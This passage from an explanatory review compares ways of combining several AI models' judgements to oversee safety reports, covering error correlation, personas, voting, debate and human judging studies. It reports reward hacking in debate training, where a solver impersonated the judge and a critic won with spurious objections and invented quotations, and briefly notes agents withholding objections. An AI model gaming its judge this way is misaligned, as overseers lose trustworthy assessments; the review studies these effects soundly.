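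In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to a single oracle with some noise. This figure is higher but easy to misread.

Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three models face the same outcome, which alone makes their errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcome, with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the outcomes are yes, the outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors and the guessing contributes 0.04. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29,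 or 0.86. So a correlation of 0.77 does not show that the models reason alike. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested whether pooling models' answers helps on professional questions. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, so correct answers were often outvoted. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

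Weak models probably lowered the vote's score too, since the worst one scored 57.7 percent and its vote counted as much as the best model's. The vote still beat eleven of the fifteen models and exceeded the models' average score by about ten points. An official would gain from such a vote unless they know which model is best, in which case they should ask that model.

Some of the hardest legal questions depended on a document that the researchers had not given the models, and using models from different vendors can't make up for a missing document. If the official leaves the wiring diagram out of the file, every company's model will miss the shared circuit.

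According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), different company names are weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train their models on overlapping public text, sometimes derive them from a common base, and test them on the same benchmarks.

Changing the model still changes many decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If all the firms had used one model for the same job description, 75 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, only about 20 percent received none. With purely random rankings, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, so 20 percent is not an error rate.

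### Whether prompts can supply the same independence

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, provides the most direct comparison between varying the prompt and varying the vendor. Models from seven companies checked product data, for example whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Each model did this under three differently written prompts. Three companies' models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one company's model with three prompts.

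Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 when one model answered under two prompts, and 0.34 between models from different vendors. Under the formula for the effective number of independent voters, three prompts are equivalent to about 1.46 voters and models from three vendors to about 1.79. If three runs of a single prompt count as one voter, which is roughly true when sampling adds no variety, then changing the prompt added a little under 60 percent as much independence as changing the vendor.

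That is a rough estimate from one task, and the gap in accuracy is uncertain. Scarinci and colleagues advise treating differences of less than about two points as unresolved. For 89 percent of the products, the reference answer was one the panel of models had already agreed with, and no person had checked most of those. The choice of model mattered far more than either kind of variety, since accuracy ranged from 76 to 93 percent between companies. The prompts were different versions of the same request, and none told the model to take an opposing side.

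*Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a September 2026 study, tested prompts that differ much more. It used 23 models with downloadable weights, from 11 vendor families, and 50 deliberately extreme personas. The personas include a Zen master who speaks in riddles, a pirate captain, and an industrial safety inspector who looks for single points of failure.

The researchers wanted to know whether a team does better as its personas become more different. They gave each model the sentence describing each persona and recorded the list of numbers with which the model represents that sentence. They then calculated how similar these representations were, on a scale where 1 means that two point in the same direction. For a team of three personas, the similarities form a table S with three rows and three columns, and its determinant,

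D = det(S),

measures how different the team is. If every pair has the same similarity s, this works out as D = 1 − 3s² + 2s³. Three personas with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.03, and three with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.5.

For each model, the researchers ranked all 19,600 possible teams of three and chose eleven, from the most alike to the most different. Each team discussed questions for three rounds. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the 23 models, compared with a discussion without personas.

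| Task | Three nearly identical personas | Three very different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Academic questions | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Common-sense questions | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Facts in short biographies | −7.1 points | −3.8 points |

Adding personas of any kind reduced accuracy, though making them more different from one another recovered part of the loss. Teams with more varied personas did not disagree more in their first answers. This suggests that the official can write very different prompts, and the model can register the differences, without producing more varied verdicts. Giving the agents different sampling temperatures also made no measurable difference.

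The researchers suggest that playing a role uses capacity that a small model needs for the task. The penalty was indeed smaller for more capable models. The largest, Llama 4 Scout, did better with very different personas than in a vote over nine plain answers, by four percentage points on one benchmark and two on another. The averages also depend partly on one model, Ministral 3 8B, whose score on the common-sense questions fell from 72 to 39 percent when given very different personas. Without it, the average loss on that task shrinks from 4.4 to 3.1 points.

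A larger reason for caution is that these personas had nothing to do with the questions. There is no reason to expect a pirate captain persona to help with school mathematics, but a safety inspector might be more useful on a safety report. When Naik and colleagues assigned different checks to copies of one model, the copies' votes on mathematical proofs became less correlated. The persona results are therefore evidence against variety for its own sake, but they are weak evidence about prompts that give each copy a different job. The political debates also showed that an agent may not keep to its assigned role in discussion.

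### Why mixed teams overturn more errors but lose to a vote

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also tested 80 teams of three different models. Each team discussed every question for three rounds, which produced nine replies. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote of nine separate answers, three from each of the same models. The vote scored 89.4 percent and the discussion 88.4 percent, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding (95 percent confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of problems, the vote led by 0.93 points.

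Yet when the majority was wrong in the first round, the mixed teams overturned it 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of copies.

The two findings are consistent because they compare discussion with different baselines. The overturning rates measure changes from a team's first-round vote, which has only three answers, while the control has nine. In ten of the mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent in the first-round vote to 87.2 percent after one exchange, then stayed almost level. Discussion therefore improved on the three initial answers, but collecting six more separate answers improved on them slightly more.

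For example, suppose three models vote on a question. One always gives the right answer, and the other two are each right 40 percent of the time and otherwise give the same wrong answer. If each model answers once, the majority is wrong whenever both weaker models are wrong, which happens 36 percent of the time. If each answers three times, a majority takes five right answers. The reliable model supplies three, so the vote is wrong only when fewer than two of the other six answers are right, which happens 23 percent of the time. The extra answers remove about a third of the wrong majorities, even though no model has read another's reply.

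An overturning rate also leaves out the right answers that agents abandon during discussion. Across the study, agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 percent, so the net gain from discussion was 3.6 percentage points.

The 63.7 and 42.9 percent rates concern different questions, so the gap between them also doesn't show that models from different vendors are better at discussion. Copies of one model mostly reach a wrong majority on questions that model usually gets wrong, and then no member can contribute much. In a mixed team, two weaker models may have outvoted a stronger one that knows the answer. The accuracy of mixed teams closely followed their members' ability, from 75.6 percent for three weak models to 93.7 percent for three strong ones.

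Three strong models were also the only combination that did significantly better with discussion than with a vote, by 0.44 points. The official would consult strong models, so the average loss of 1.04 points may not apply to her. Both differences are too small to be the basis for how she runs her office.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* recommends pooling several small models and voting, because some teams beat their best member by ten points or more. But each team gave nine answers, while its best member gave only one. A weak model can gain a great deal from repeated answers alone. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26 to 69 percent on the common-sense questions when it voted over nine of its own answers. Measuring what the other vendors' models added would require comparing the team with a vote over nine answers from its best member.

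### Differences that a vendor's name does not capture

A model from a second vendor might be more useful in a separate role than in a discussion among equals. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. An advocate and a challenger each proposed findings backed by quotations. An auditor then read the quotations without knowing what they were supposed to prove. Software computed a verdict from the findings the auditor accepted, and the panel abstained if the auditor accepted none.

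The researchers first used Alibaba's Qwen 27B in every role, then replaced the auditor with Google's Gemma 31B, which they expected to share fewer of Qwen's errors. To test this, they counted the panel's errors on claims that Qwen had misjudged alone, leaving out claims on which the panel gave no verdict. The panel was wrong on 24 of 52 claims with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. Chance could explain the difference, but the results show no sign of the expected benefit.

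The models' separate judgements suggest why. To compare them, the researchers used

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of claims on which two judges were both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means that errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they always fall on the same claims. Between Qwen 27B and Gemma it was 0.78. Between Qwen 27B and the smaller Qwen 9B it was only 0.52.

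A model from a different vendor could also make very different errors. Nvidia's Nemotron had a κ of 0.28 with Qwen 9B, the lowest between any two single judges. But Nemotron was right on only 99 of the 300 claims, so an overseer would gain little from its independence.

Many of the errors that Qwen 27B and Gemma shared came from caution. One claim named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. Both models answered that there was not enough information, while the smaller Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. The researchers had developed the prompt with Qwen 9B and switched off reasoning in all the models, so the larger models might behave differently with another prompt or with reasoning on.

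Models also differ in their post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different post-training and counted how often they hedged with phrases such as "perhaps" and "it seems". One version, trained on the output of a reasoning model, hedged in 34 percent of its replies to a copy of itself and 16 percent of its replies to two of the other versions. This 18-point gap was larger than any hedging gap they found between similar models from four companies. When they told the models to be thoughtful sceptics, a gap of about 15 points remained, so the role prompt did not override the effect of training.

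However, hedging is a matter of style, and the study did not measure whether the models made different mistakes. The result also depends heavily on the Llama version trained for reasoning. On a scale of how differently a panel's members write, a panel of three Llama versions that included the reasoning version scored 0.251, while a panel of models from three companies scored 0.034. When the researchers replaced the reasoning version with another Llama version, the score fell to 0.005. The study gives a reason to ask how developers trained a model, but no evidence that models with different post-training would catch each other's errors.

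Training a model again in the same way adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges made from the same Qwen model by the same procedure, differing only in the random choices made during training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added only 0.11 to the panel's effective number of voters.

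It may be better to choose models by measuring their differences directly, as the 2026 study *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* did with a score for how differently models produce their answers. The study compared the 200 most diverse groups of models with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks, though often by less than one percentage point. The largest reduction was 4.3 percentage points, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 percentage points more questions unanswered. Unanswered questions are useful to an official because she then knows to look into them herself.

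These results suggest that the office could keep its single contract and use two different models from the same company instead of copies of one model. Kim and colleagues and Kohli both found that such pairs shared only slightly more errors than pairs from different companies, and in the fact-checking study the two Qwen models were less alike than Qwen 27B and Gemma. The office would have to check that neither model is built on the other, though. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other's text-only family, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong.

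### What each arrangement costs

The fact-checking study measured accuracy and computing costs for several arrangements on the same claims:

| Arrangement | Right, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B alone | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote over five answers from Qwen 9B | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Panel of roles, all Qwen 9B | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Panel of roles, all Qwen 27B | 156 | 16,709 | 299 |
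| Panel of roles, Qwen 27B with a Gemma auditor | 164 | 16,723 | 169 |
| Panel of roles, models from three vendors | 161 | 17,876 | 169 |

All the panels used four to five times as many tokens as a single judge and were right less often, largely because they abstained on almost half of the claims. When Pavlíček and colleagues used Qwen 9B's own verdict whenever its panel abstained, the combination was right on 195 claims, about the same as the vote. Adding vendors barely changed the number of tokens. Running time depended more on each model's speed than on its vendor.

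In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, three copies of a model that discussed a question for three rounds produced about as much text as nine separate answers. But because the copies read one another's replies, they used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Giving the copies personas increased the time by another quarter.

Long discussions can also exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. When this happened, some agents returned empty answers, which the researchers had to score as wrong. In one comparison this made discussion look 1.8 points worse than voting, and the gap disappeared when they enlarged the window. An official who gives several agents a long safety report would need to watch for this problem.

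Running the models is cheap, at least for short texts. Scarinci and colleagues paid $290.50 for 267,246 judgements from seven companies' models, or about a tenth of a cent each. Even if assessing a long safety report cost a thousand times as much, each judgement would cost about a dollar.

None of these studies measured the cost of contracts, security reviews or staff time, so they do not show that a second vendor is expensive. That claim is plausible, because a single day of a security reviewer's time would probably cost more than a hundred such judgements. If so, these unmeasured costs matter far more to the official's choice than the difference in computing costs. The studies also did not measure the cost of writing and testing good role prompts, which could be large. Naik and colleagues needed flawed proofs with marked errors to find good prompts.

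Some of the experiments also suggest how an office could use several vendors' models without a separate contract for each. Manrique and colleagues reached all fifteen of their models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many vendors. An office that did this would deal with only one supplier, but that supplier and the vendors of the models it used would still receive the report.

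Pavlíček and colleagues ran downloadable models from three vendors on one machine. An office that did the same could consult several companies' models without sending the safety report to any of those companies. This removes the strongest security argument for relying on copies of one model. The office would have to buy and maintain the machine, and it might have to accept weaker advice. On the Colombian law questions, downloadable models averaged 71.6 percent and proprietary ones 80.4 percent, though the best downloadable model, GLM 5.2, scored 85.6 percent.

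The office would have to repeat some of the testing with either arrangement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the overlap in errors again whenever a vendor updates a model, and an update could also change how a model responds to a role prompt. With three vendors, the office would have to follow three update schedules.

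## Instructions, protocols and training meant to preserve disagreement

Even after an office has chosen its models and written their prompts, the agents may drop a correct objection during discussion or outvote it at the end. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting what agents read, changing how a panel's answers are combined into a decision, and training the models differently. Several of these methods need past cases with known answers, and an office that oversees chemical stores may have only a few dozen.

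### During discussion

Telling agents to answer honestly is easy, and it reduced withholding in the hiring-panel experiment, but it can't help when agents have really changed their minds. Controlling which agents read one another is a stronger measure.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, built a system called DEAR that makes this choice again after every round. Software compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning in pairs and gives each pair a similarity e_ij between 0 and 1. For agent i in a group of V agents, it then calculates

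b_ij = e_ij / (E_i + V) and u_i = V / (E_i + V),

where E_i is the sum of agent i's similarities to the others. The first number stands for the agent's tendency to consult agent j, and the second for its uncertainty. In a group of three, similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give tendencies of 0.21 and 0.07 and an uncertainty of 0.71. A small trained network uses these numbers to decide which replies each agent will see, and a second network adjusts each agent's sampling settings, including its temperature. Training rewards both networks when the group's final answer is right and leaves the language models themselves unchanged.

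These numbers do not measure whether an answer is right. If three copies overlook the shared circuit and explain their approval in nearly identical words, their uncertainty falls to 0.6, the lowest possible value for a group of three. The networks can learn only which patterns of similarity and which agents tended to lead to right answers in training.

Even so, DEAR scored higher than a plain vote. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 72.3 percent on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 65.2 percent for the vote, and 73.7 percent on four sets of other questions, compared with 68.2 percent. DEAR used about two and a half times as many tokens as the vote, but the extra tokens don't explain the gain. A vote over 16 separate answers used more tokens than DEAR and scored only 66.6 percent on the mathematics problems and 66.9 percent on the other questions.

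Unlike the votes, DEAR had the advantage of training on questions with known answers and tuning the temperature. But accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues cut every link between the agents and kept the rest of the system, so the exchange seems to have contributed. Accuracy also fell when every agent read all the others. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR averaged 62.6 percent on mathematics and ordinary discussion averaged 49.3 percent, though the results for this newer model compare DEAR only with other forms of discussion, not with a vote. The main results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how often DEAR protected a correct minority.

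Copies of a model favour replies labelled as their own, so hiding who wrote each answer might help and would be a simpler change. But the relabelling experiment did not test whether a group decides better without labels.

For open-ended work, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, gave each agent a "lens", a prompt that prescribes a way of thinking, such as logical analysis, emotional reasoning or analogy. The software repeated this prompt in every round, and each agent read only the two replies that differed most from its own.

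Five copies of a model wrote stories, arguments, scientific ideas and solutions to practical problems, and a sixth copy picked the best reply. The researchers repeated this many times for each task and measured how much the chosen replies varied. Their score runs from 1 for five identical replies to 5 for five replies with nothing in common. A much larger AI model graded quality out of 100. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

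| Method | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Gemma 3 12B | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five separate replies | 1.96 | 2.16 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| Ordinary discussion | 1.91 | 2.08 | 77.8 | 83.2 |
| Discussion with professional personas | 2.01 | 2.20 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| Discussion with lenses and limited reading | 2.41 | 2.56 | 77.8 | 82.9 |

Discussion reduced variety by only about 3 or 4 percent in both model families. Lenses and limited reading more than made up for the loss and kept nearly all of the gain in quality. In a small check of 40 tasks, human annotators found the lens method's replies more varied than those from ordinary discussion in 35 cases.

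Professional personas gave the Qwen agents more varied first drafts, but the variety then faded about as fast as it did among identical copies. It faded more slowly with lenses, and most slowly when the only change was to limit what the agents read. An instruction given once may therefore do less to preserve variety than a rule about what an agent reads in every round.

The official could use this method to collect ways the store could fail, and one unusual suggestion might lead her to the shared circuit. But the score rewards any difference in wording or subject, useful or not. Nguyen and colleagues also describe cases where the extra variety produced replies that strayed from the task or broke its rules.

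### At the decision

An agent can keep a correct answer throughout a discussion and still be outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel*, three agents from different vendors discussed 1,754 benchmark questions and ended in a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits, about one in four. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, so the researchers trained a program to recognise when the dissenter was right.

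The program is a set of decision trees, not a language model. It uses 22 features of each discussion, such as how often agents changed sides, whether the dissenter offered new arguments and how many times other agents endorsed the dissenter's reasoning. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o, which grades the arguments without knowing the right answer. The program estimates the probability that the dissenter is right and overturns the majority when the estimate passes a threshold.

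A cautious rule based mostly on the agents' behaviour did better than using GPT-4o as an additional judge. The rule overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by (39 − 9)/1,754, or 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, judging from the discussions, overturned 164 majorities, 94 of them wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably overstated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points, but they also chose that threshold after the fact. They measured both gains against a vote taken after discussion, so the results don't show whether the program would beat a plain vote on the agents' first answers. An official with only a few reports to decide could read both sides of every split herself.

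Protecting dissenters doesn't help when all the agents agree. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to detect unanimous answers that a person should not trust. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. The method sets a probability cutoff that the right answer met at about that rate in past cases, then keeps every answer to a new case whose probability meets the cutoff.

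Suppose the official has 19 old reports with known verdicts and wants the set to contain the right verdict 90 percent of the time. For each old report, three agents state a probability for approval and for rejection, and the software averages them. It then ranks the 19 average probabilities given to the right verdicts from highest to lowest. The cut-off is the probability in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounded up, where n is the number of old reports and α is the allowed miss rate. Here that is position 18, the second lowest. If that probability is 0.15, the software keeps any verdict with an average probability of at least 0.15.

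For a new report, the agents give approval probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65. All three recommend approval, but the average probability of rejection is 0.20, so both verdicts stay in the set and the software passes the report to the official. For another report, they give 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94. The average probability of rejection is now 0.06, so only approval stays in the set and the software accepts it without asking the official.

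This guarantee is an average over all reports, so it may not hold for each kind. If one report in five is flawed, the method could miss the right verdict on half of the flawed reports and still be right 90 percent of the time overall. The guarantee also requires new reports to resemble the old ones, and reports on a new kind of chemical store may not. With fewer than 19 old cases, the method could guarantee 95 percent only by keeping both verdicts every time.

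If the agents are all confident that the pumps are safe, rejection will receive almost no probability and the software will accept the approval. The method can catch a shared error only when the agents' stated probabilities leave some doubt.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions from eight subjects, with models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. After four rounds, the agents agreed on a right answer to 3,434 questions and on a wrong answer to 586. With a target of 95 percent, the method flagged 81.9 percent of the wrong agreements but also 31.9 percent of the right ones. About 4 percent of the agreements it did not flag were wrong, compared with 15 percent of all agreements.

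Simpler rules catch nearly as many wrong agreements. One is to accept an answer only if its average probability is at least 0.95. Another is to flag every question on which the agents' first answers differed, which requires no probabilities. Going by the reported counts, this second rule would have caught about 469 of the 586 wrong agreements, since that many began as disagreements.

| Rule for asking a person | Wrong agreements flagged | Right agreements flagged |
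|---|---|---|
| Conformal set holds more than one answer | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Average probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| First answers differed | 80.0% | at least 39% |

The last rule flags more correct answers than the others, but an office could apply it without any discussion or past cases. The conformal method adds a guarantee and a list of the answers it hasn't ruled out. That list doesn't help with a yes-or-no decision, because it can only contain both verdicts.

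The averages also combine very different results across subjects. In law, the method flagged 97.5 percent of wrong agreements and 95.9 percent of right ones, so a person would have to check nearly all of them. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4 percent of wrong agreements, or 4 out of 35. These rules change which answers a person checks, but none makes the panel itself more accurate than a plain vote.

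### Training copies to argue opposite sides

A developer who trains copies of a model to disagree may want them to argue persuasively for opposite sides, or may want their mistakes to fall on different questions. Training that achieves the first aim doesn't necessarily achieve the second, since two copies with the same weights may argue well and still both be unable to read a wiring diagram.

To train for persuasion, a developer has two copies of a model argue opposite sides and asks a judge how likely each is to be right. Each copy's reward is the judge's confidence in its side. If the judge is 70 percent confident in one side, that copy receives 0.7 and its opponent 0.3, so raising one copy's reward lowers the other's. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is true, so a copy defending a false answer still receives more for defending it well. As in the original debate proposal, the developer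 hopes the true side will be easier to defend.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gave an early demonstration in 2024, with debaters built from Llama 3 8B and a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The debaters could read a short story, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. For the same side of the same debate, the researchers generated two speeches, y_0 and y_1, with rewards r_0 and r_1. They then trained the debater to prefer y_0 with probability

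P(y_0 preferred) = σ(γ(r_0 − r_1)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. If γ is 10 and the speeches earn 0.7 and 0.5, the debater learns to prefer the first with a probability of 0.88.

After this training, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often, although the debaters' reward never used the answer key. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not produce a similar improvement. Showing the judge two opposing cases, written by advisers that never read each other's work, closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single one-sided adviser. So the official might get much of the benefit by asking two copies for opposite cases, without arranging a debate.

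Later experiments used training to improve the answer itself. One copy of a model solved a problem and another criticised the solution, so only the critic had an assigned position. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a concurrent experiment of this kind, in which the solver became more accurate at mathematics but the critic learned to persuade a weaker AI judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of the problems, and its developers had limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, which may have made the task artificial.

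Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems and more capable models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both solver and critic, and kept a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, they also trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

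Without a critic, the solver learned to earn higher scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes, a behavior called reward hacking. It began to write remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a solver trained on the answer key. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know to stop training before it collapses. These figures compare ways of training one solver, and the study did not test whether a trained solver and critic together beat a plain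 vote.

The judge favoured long replies, so the critic won almost every exchange until the researchers set limits of 50 to 150 words on its replies. These limits left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default.

Training also made the critic's objections less informative. The standard prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was right. So even if the official allowed such a critic to find no fault, she would learn little from its objection alone.

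When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic's arguments became worse. The critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, which supports giving both sides a chance to answer.

In a further test, a critic improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, but learned well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly. An agent can apparently recognise a mistake without being able to persuade a judge of it. The effect of debate also varies between judges. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the fall could be due to chance. A debater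 trained against one judge may learn habits that fail with another, and people are susceptible to rhetoric in their own ways.

### Training copies to make different mistakes

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) come closest to the second aim. They started with identical copies of a model and trained each on different data to make them diverge. Three copies first discussed 500 problems, and the majority's final answer to each problem served as the answer key. Each copy then trained only on its own first solutions that matched this key. A second set of copies became "critics", which revised answers after reading everyone's work but were not assigned a side to defend. The critics trained on records of discussions in which they had either kept the majority's answer or moved to it.

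The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics after one round of training. In the third row, all the copies trained on the same pooled solutions.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, no training | 51.4% | 47.2% | 16.8% | 47.2% |
| Discussion, no training | 55.7% | 53.4% | 18.2% | 51.6% |
| Discussion, same training for all copies | 56.8% | 56.8% | 19.2% | 52.4% |
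| Discussion, separate training, no critics | 50.8% | 56.6% | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Discussion, separate training and critics | 60.6% | 58.8% | 22.5% | 57.4% |

The full method beat a plain vote by 6 to 12 points. But without the trained critics, copies with separate training did no better than copies with the same training, and for GPT-3.5 they did 6 points worse. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from teaching some copies to revise answers, and the table shows little evidence that different training data helped by itself.

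Separate training may matter more when repeated. Over five rounds of separate training, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8 to 66.0 percent, while a model that kept training on one shared set of solutions improved once and then declined. The separately trained copies also kept writing differently from one another.

The main measures of diversity in this study compare the text of the copies' responses. One records how low a probability a copy assigns to the others' replies. These measures don't count how often two copies get the same question wrong, so they can't show whether the copies' errors became less alike. Two copies could solve a problem in different ways and reach the same wrong answer.

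The training could even make shared errors more common. Each copy learns from solutions that match the majority, so when the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake in every copy that made it. If only one copy finds the right answer, the training discards its solution. If the official's panel trained on its own past verdicts in this way, a lone copy that noticed the shared circuit would not learn from its correct answer.

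A developer who wanted the copies to make different errors could instead reward a copy for being right where the others are wrong. The developer would need to know the correct answers, and would then have to test the copies separately on new cases and count the mistakes they share.

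## People who decide after hearing opposing AI arguments

In fixed-side debate, neither debater is allowed to concede, so a correct objection can't disappear. The person who decides may still prefer a well-written case for the wrong answer, so these experiments test people's judgement, which benchmark scores can't measure.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer. The person can question the adviser, which defends the wrong answer about half the time.

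### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States to judge claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines were ineffective.

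Each person first judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, or one copy argued for a side picked at random. People could ask questions during the exchange and gave a second verdict at the end. Each arrangement produced 448 usable sessions.

People's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two opposing advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate helped mainly because fewer people abandoned correct answers. Among people with mainstream views, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of single-adviser sessions and 8.6 percent of debates.

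After debate, people were also better at judging how sure to be. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate. After a single adviser, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50 percent.

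The comparison between the two arrangements is weaker than it looks, because the debate judges were more practised and possibly more careful. All the participants worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges' 6.9-point gain avoids this problem because it is measured against their own first answers.

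The advisers could also cite web pages that the researchers had collected, with factual sources for the true side and misinformation for the false one. Participants who recognised an unreliable website therefore had a clue about which side was false. The official would not have that clue if two debaters interpreted the same wiring diagram.

### What a single adviser would have to achieve

A real adviser should be right more often than one whose side is picked at random. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for advisers that argued for the truth and advisers that argued against it, so one can estimate how good a single adviser must be to match debate. When the adviser defended the right answer, people ended up right in about 84 percent of sessions. When it defended the wrong one, they did so in about 37 percent. If an adviser is right with probability q, people's expected accuracy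 is

0.37 + 0.47q,

which reaches the 70 percent achieved with debate when q is about 0.7. With an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time, people would be right about 79 percent of the time. This assumes that they would respond to a sincere adviser as they did to an assigned one, and that its mistakes would be no more convincing.

Hearing the other side lowers people's accuracy from about 84 to 70 percent when the adviser is right and raises it from about 37 to 70 percent when the adviser is wrong. Debate therefore helps the official catch the few bad recommendations but makes her more likely to reject sound ones. She can limit this drawback by using debate only where she has some reason to doubt the adviser, such as a disagreement among separate answers.

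The 70 percent is an average over all claims, and debate would probably offer less protection on questions the model itself gets wrong.

### Two copies of one model

The experiment by Carro and colleagues is the closest test of the official's cheap option, because both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It covers ten topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and black-hole images. A participant might decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them before losing interest. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words.

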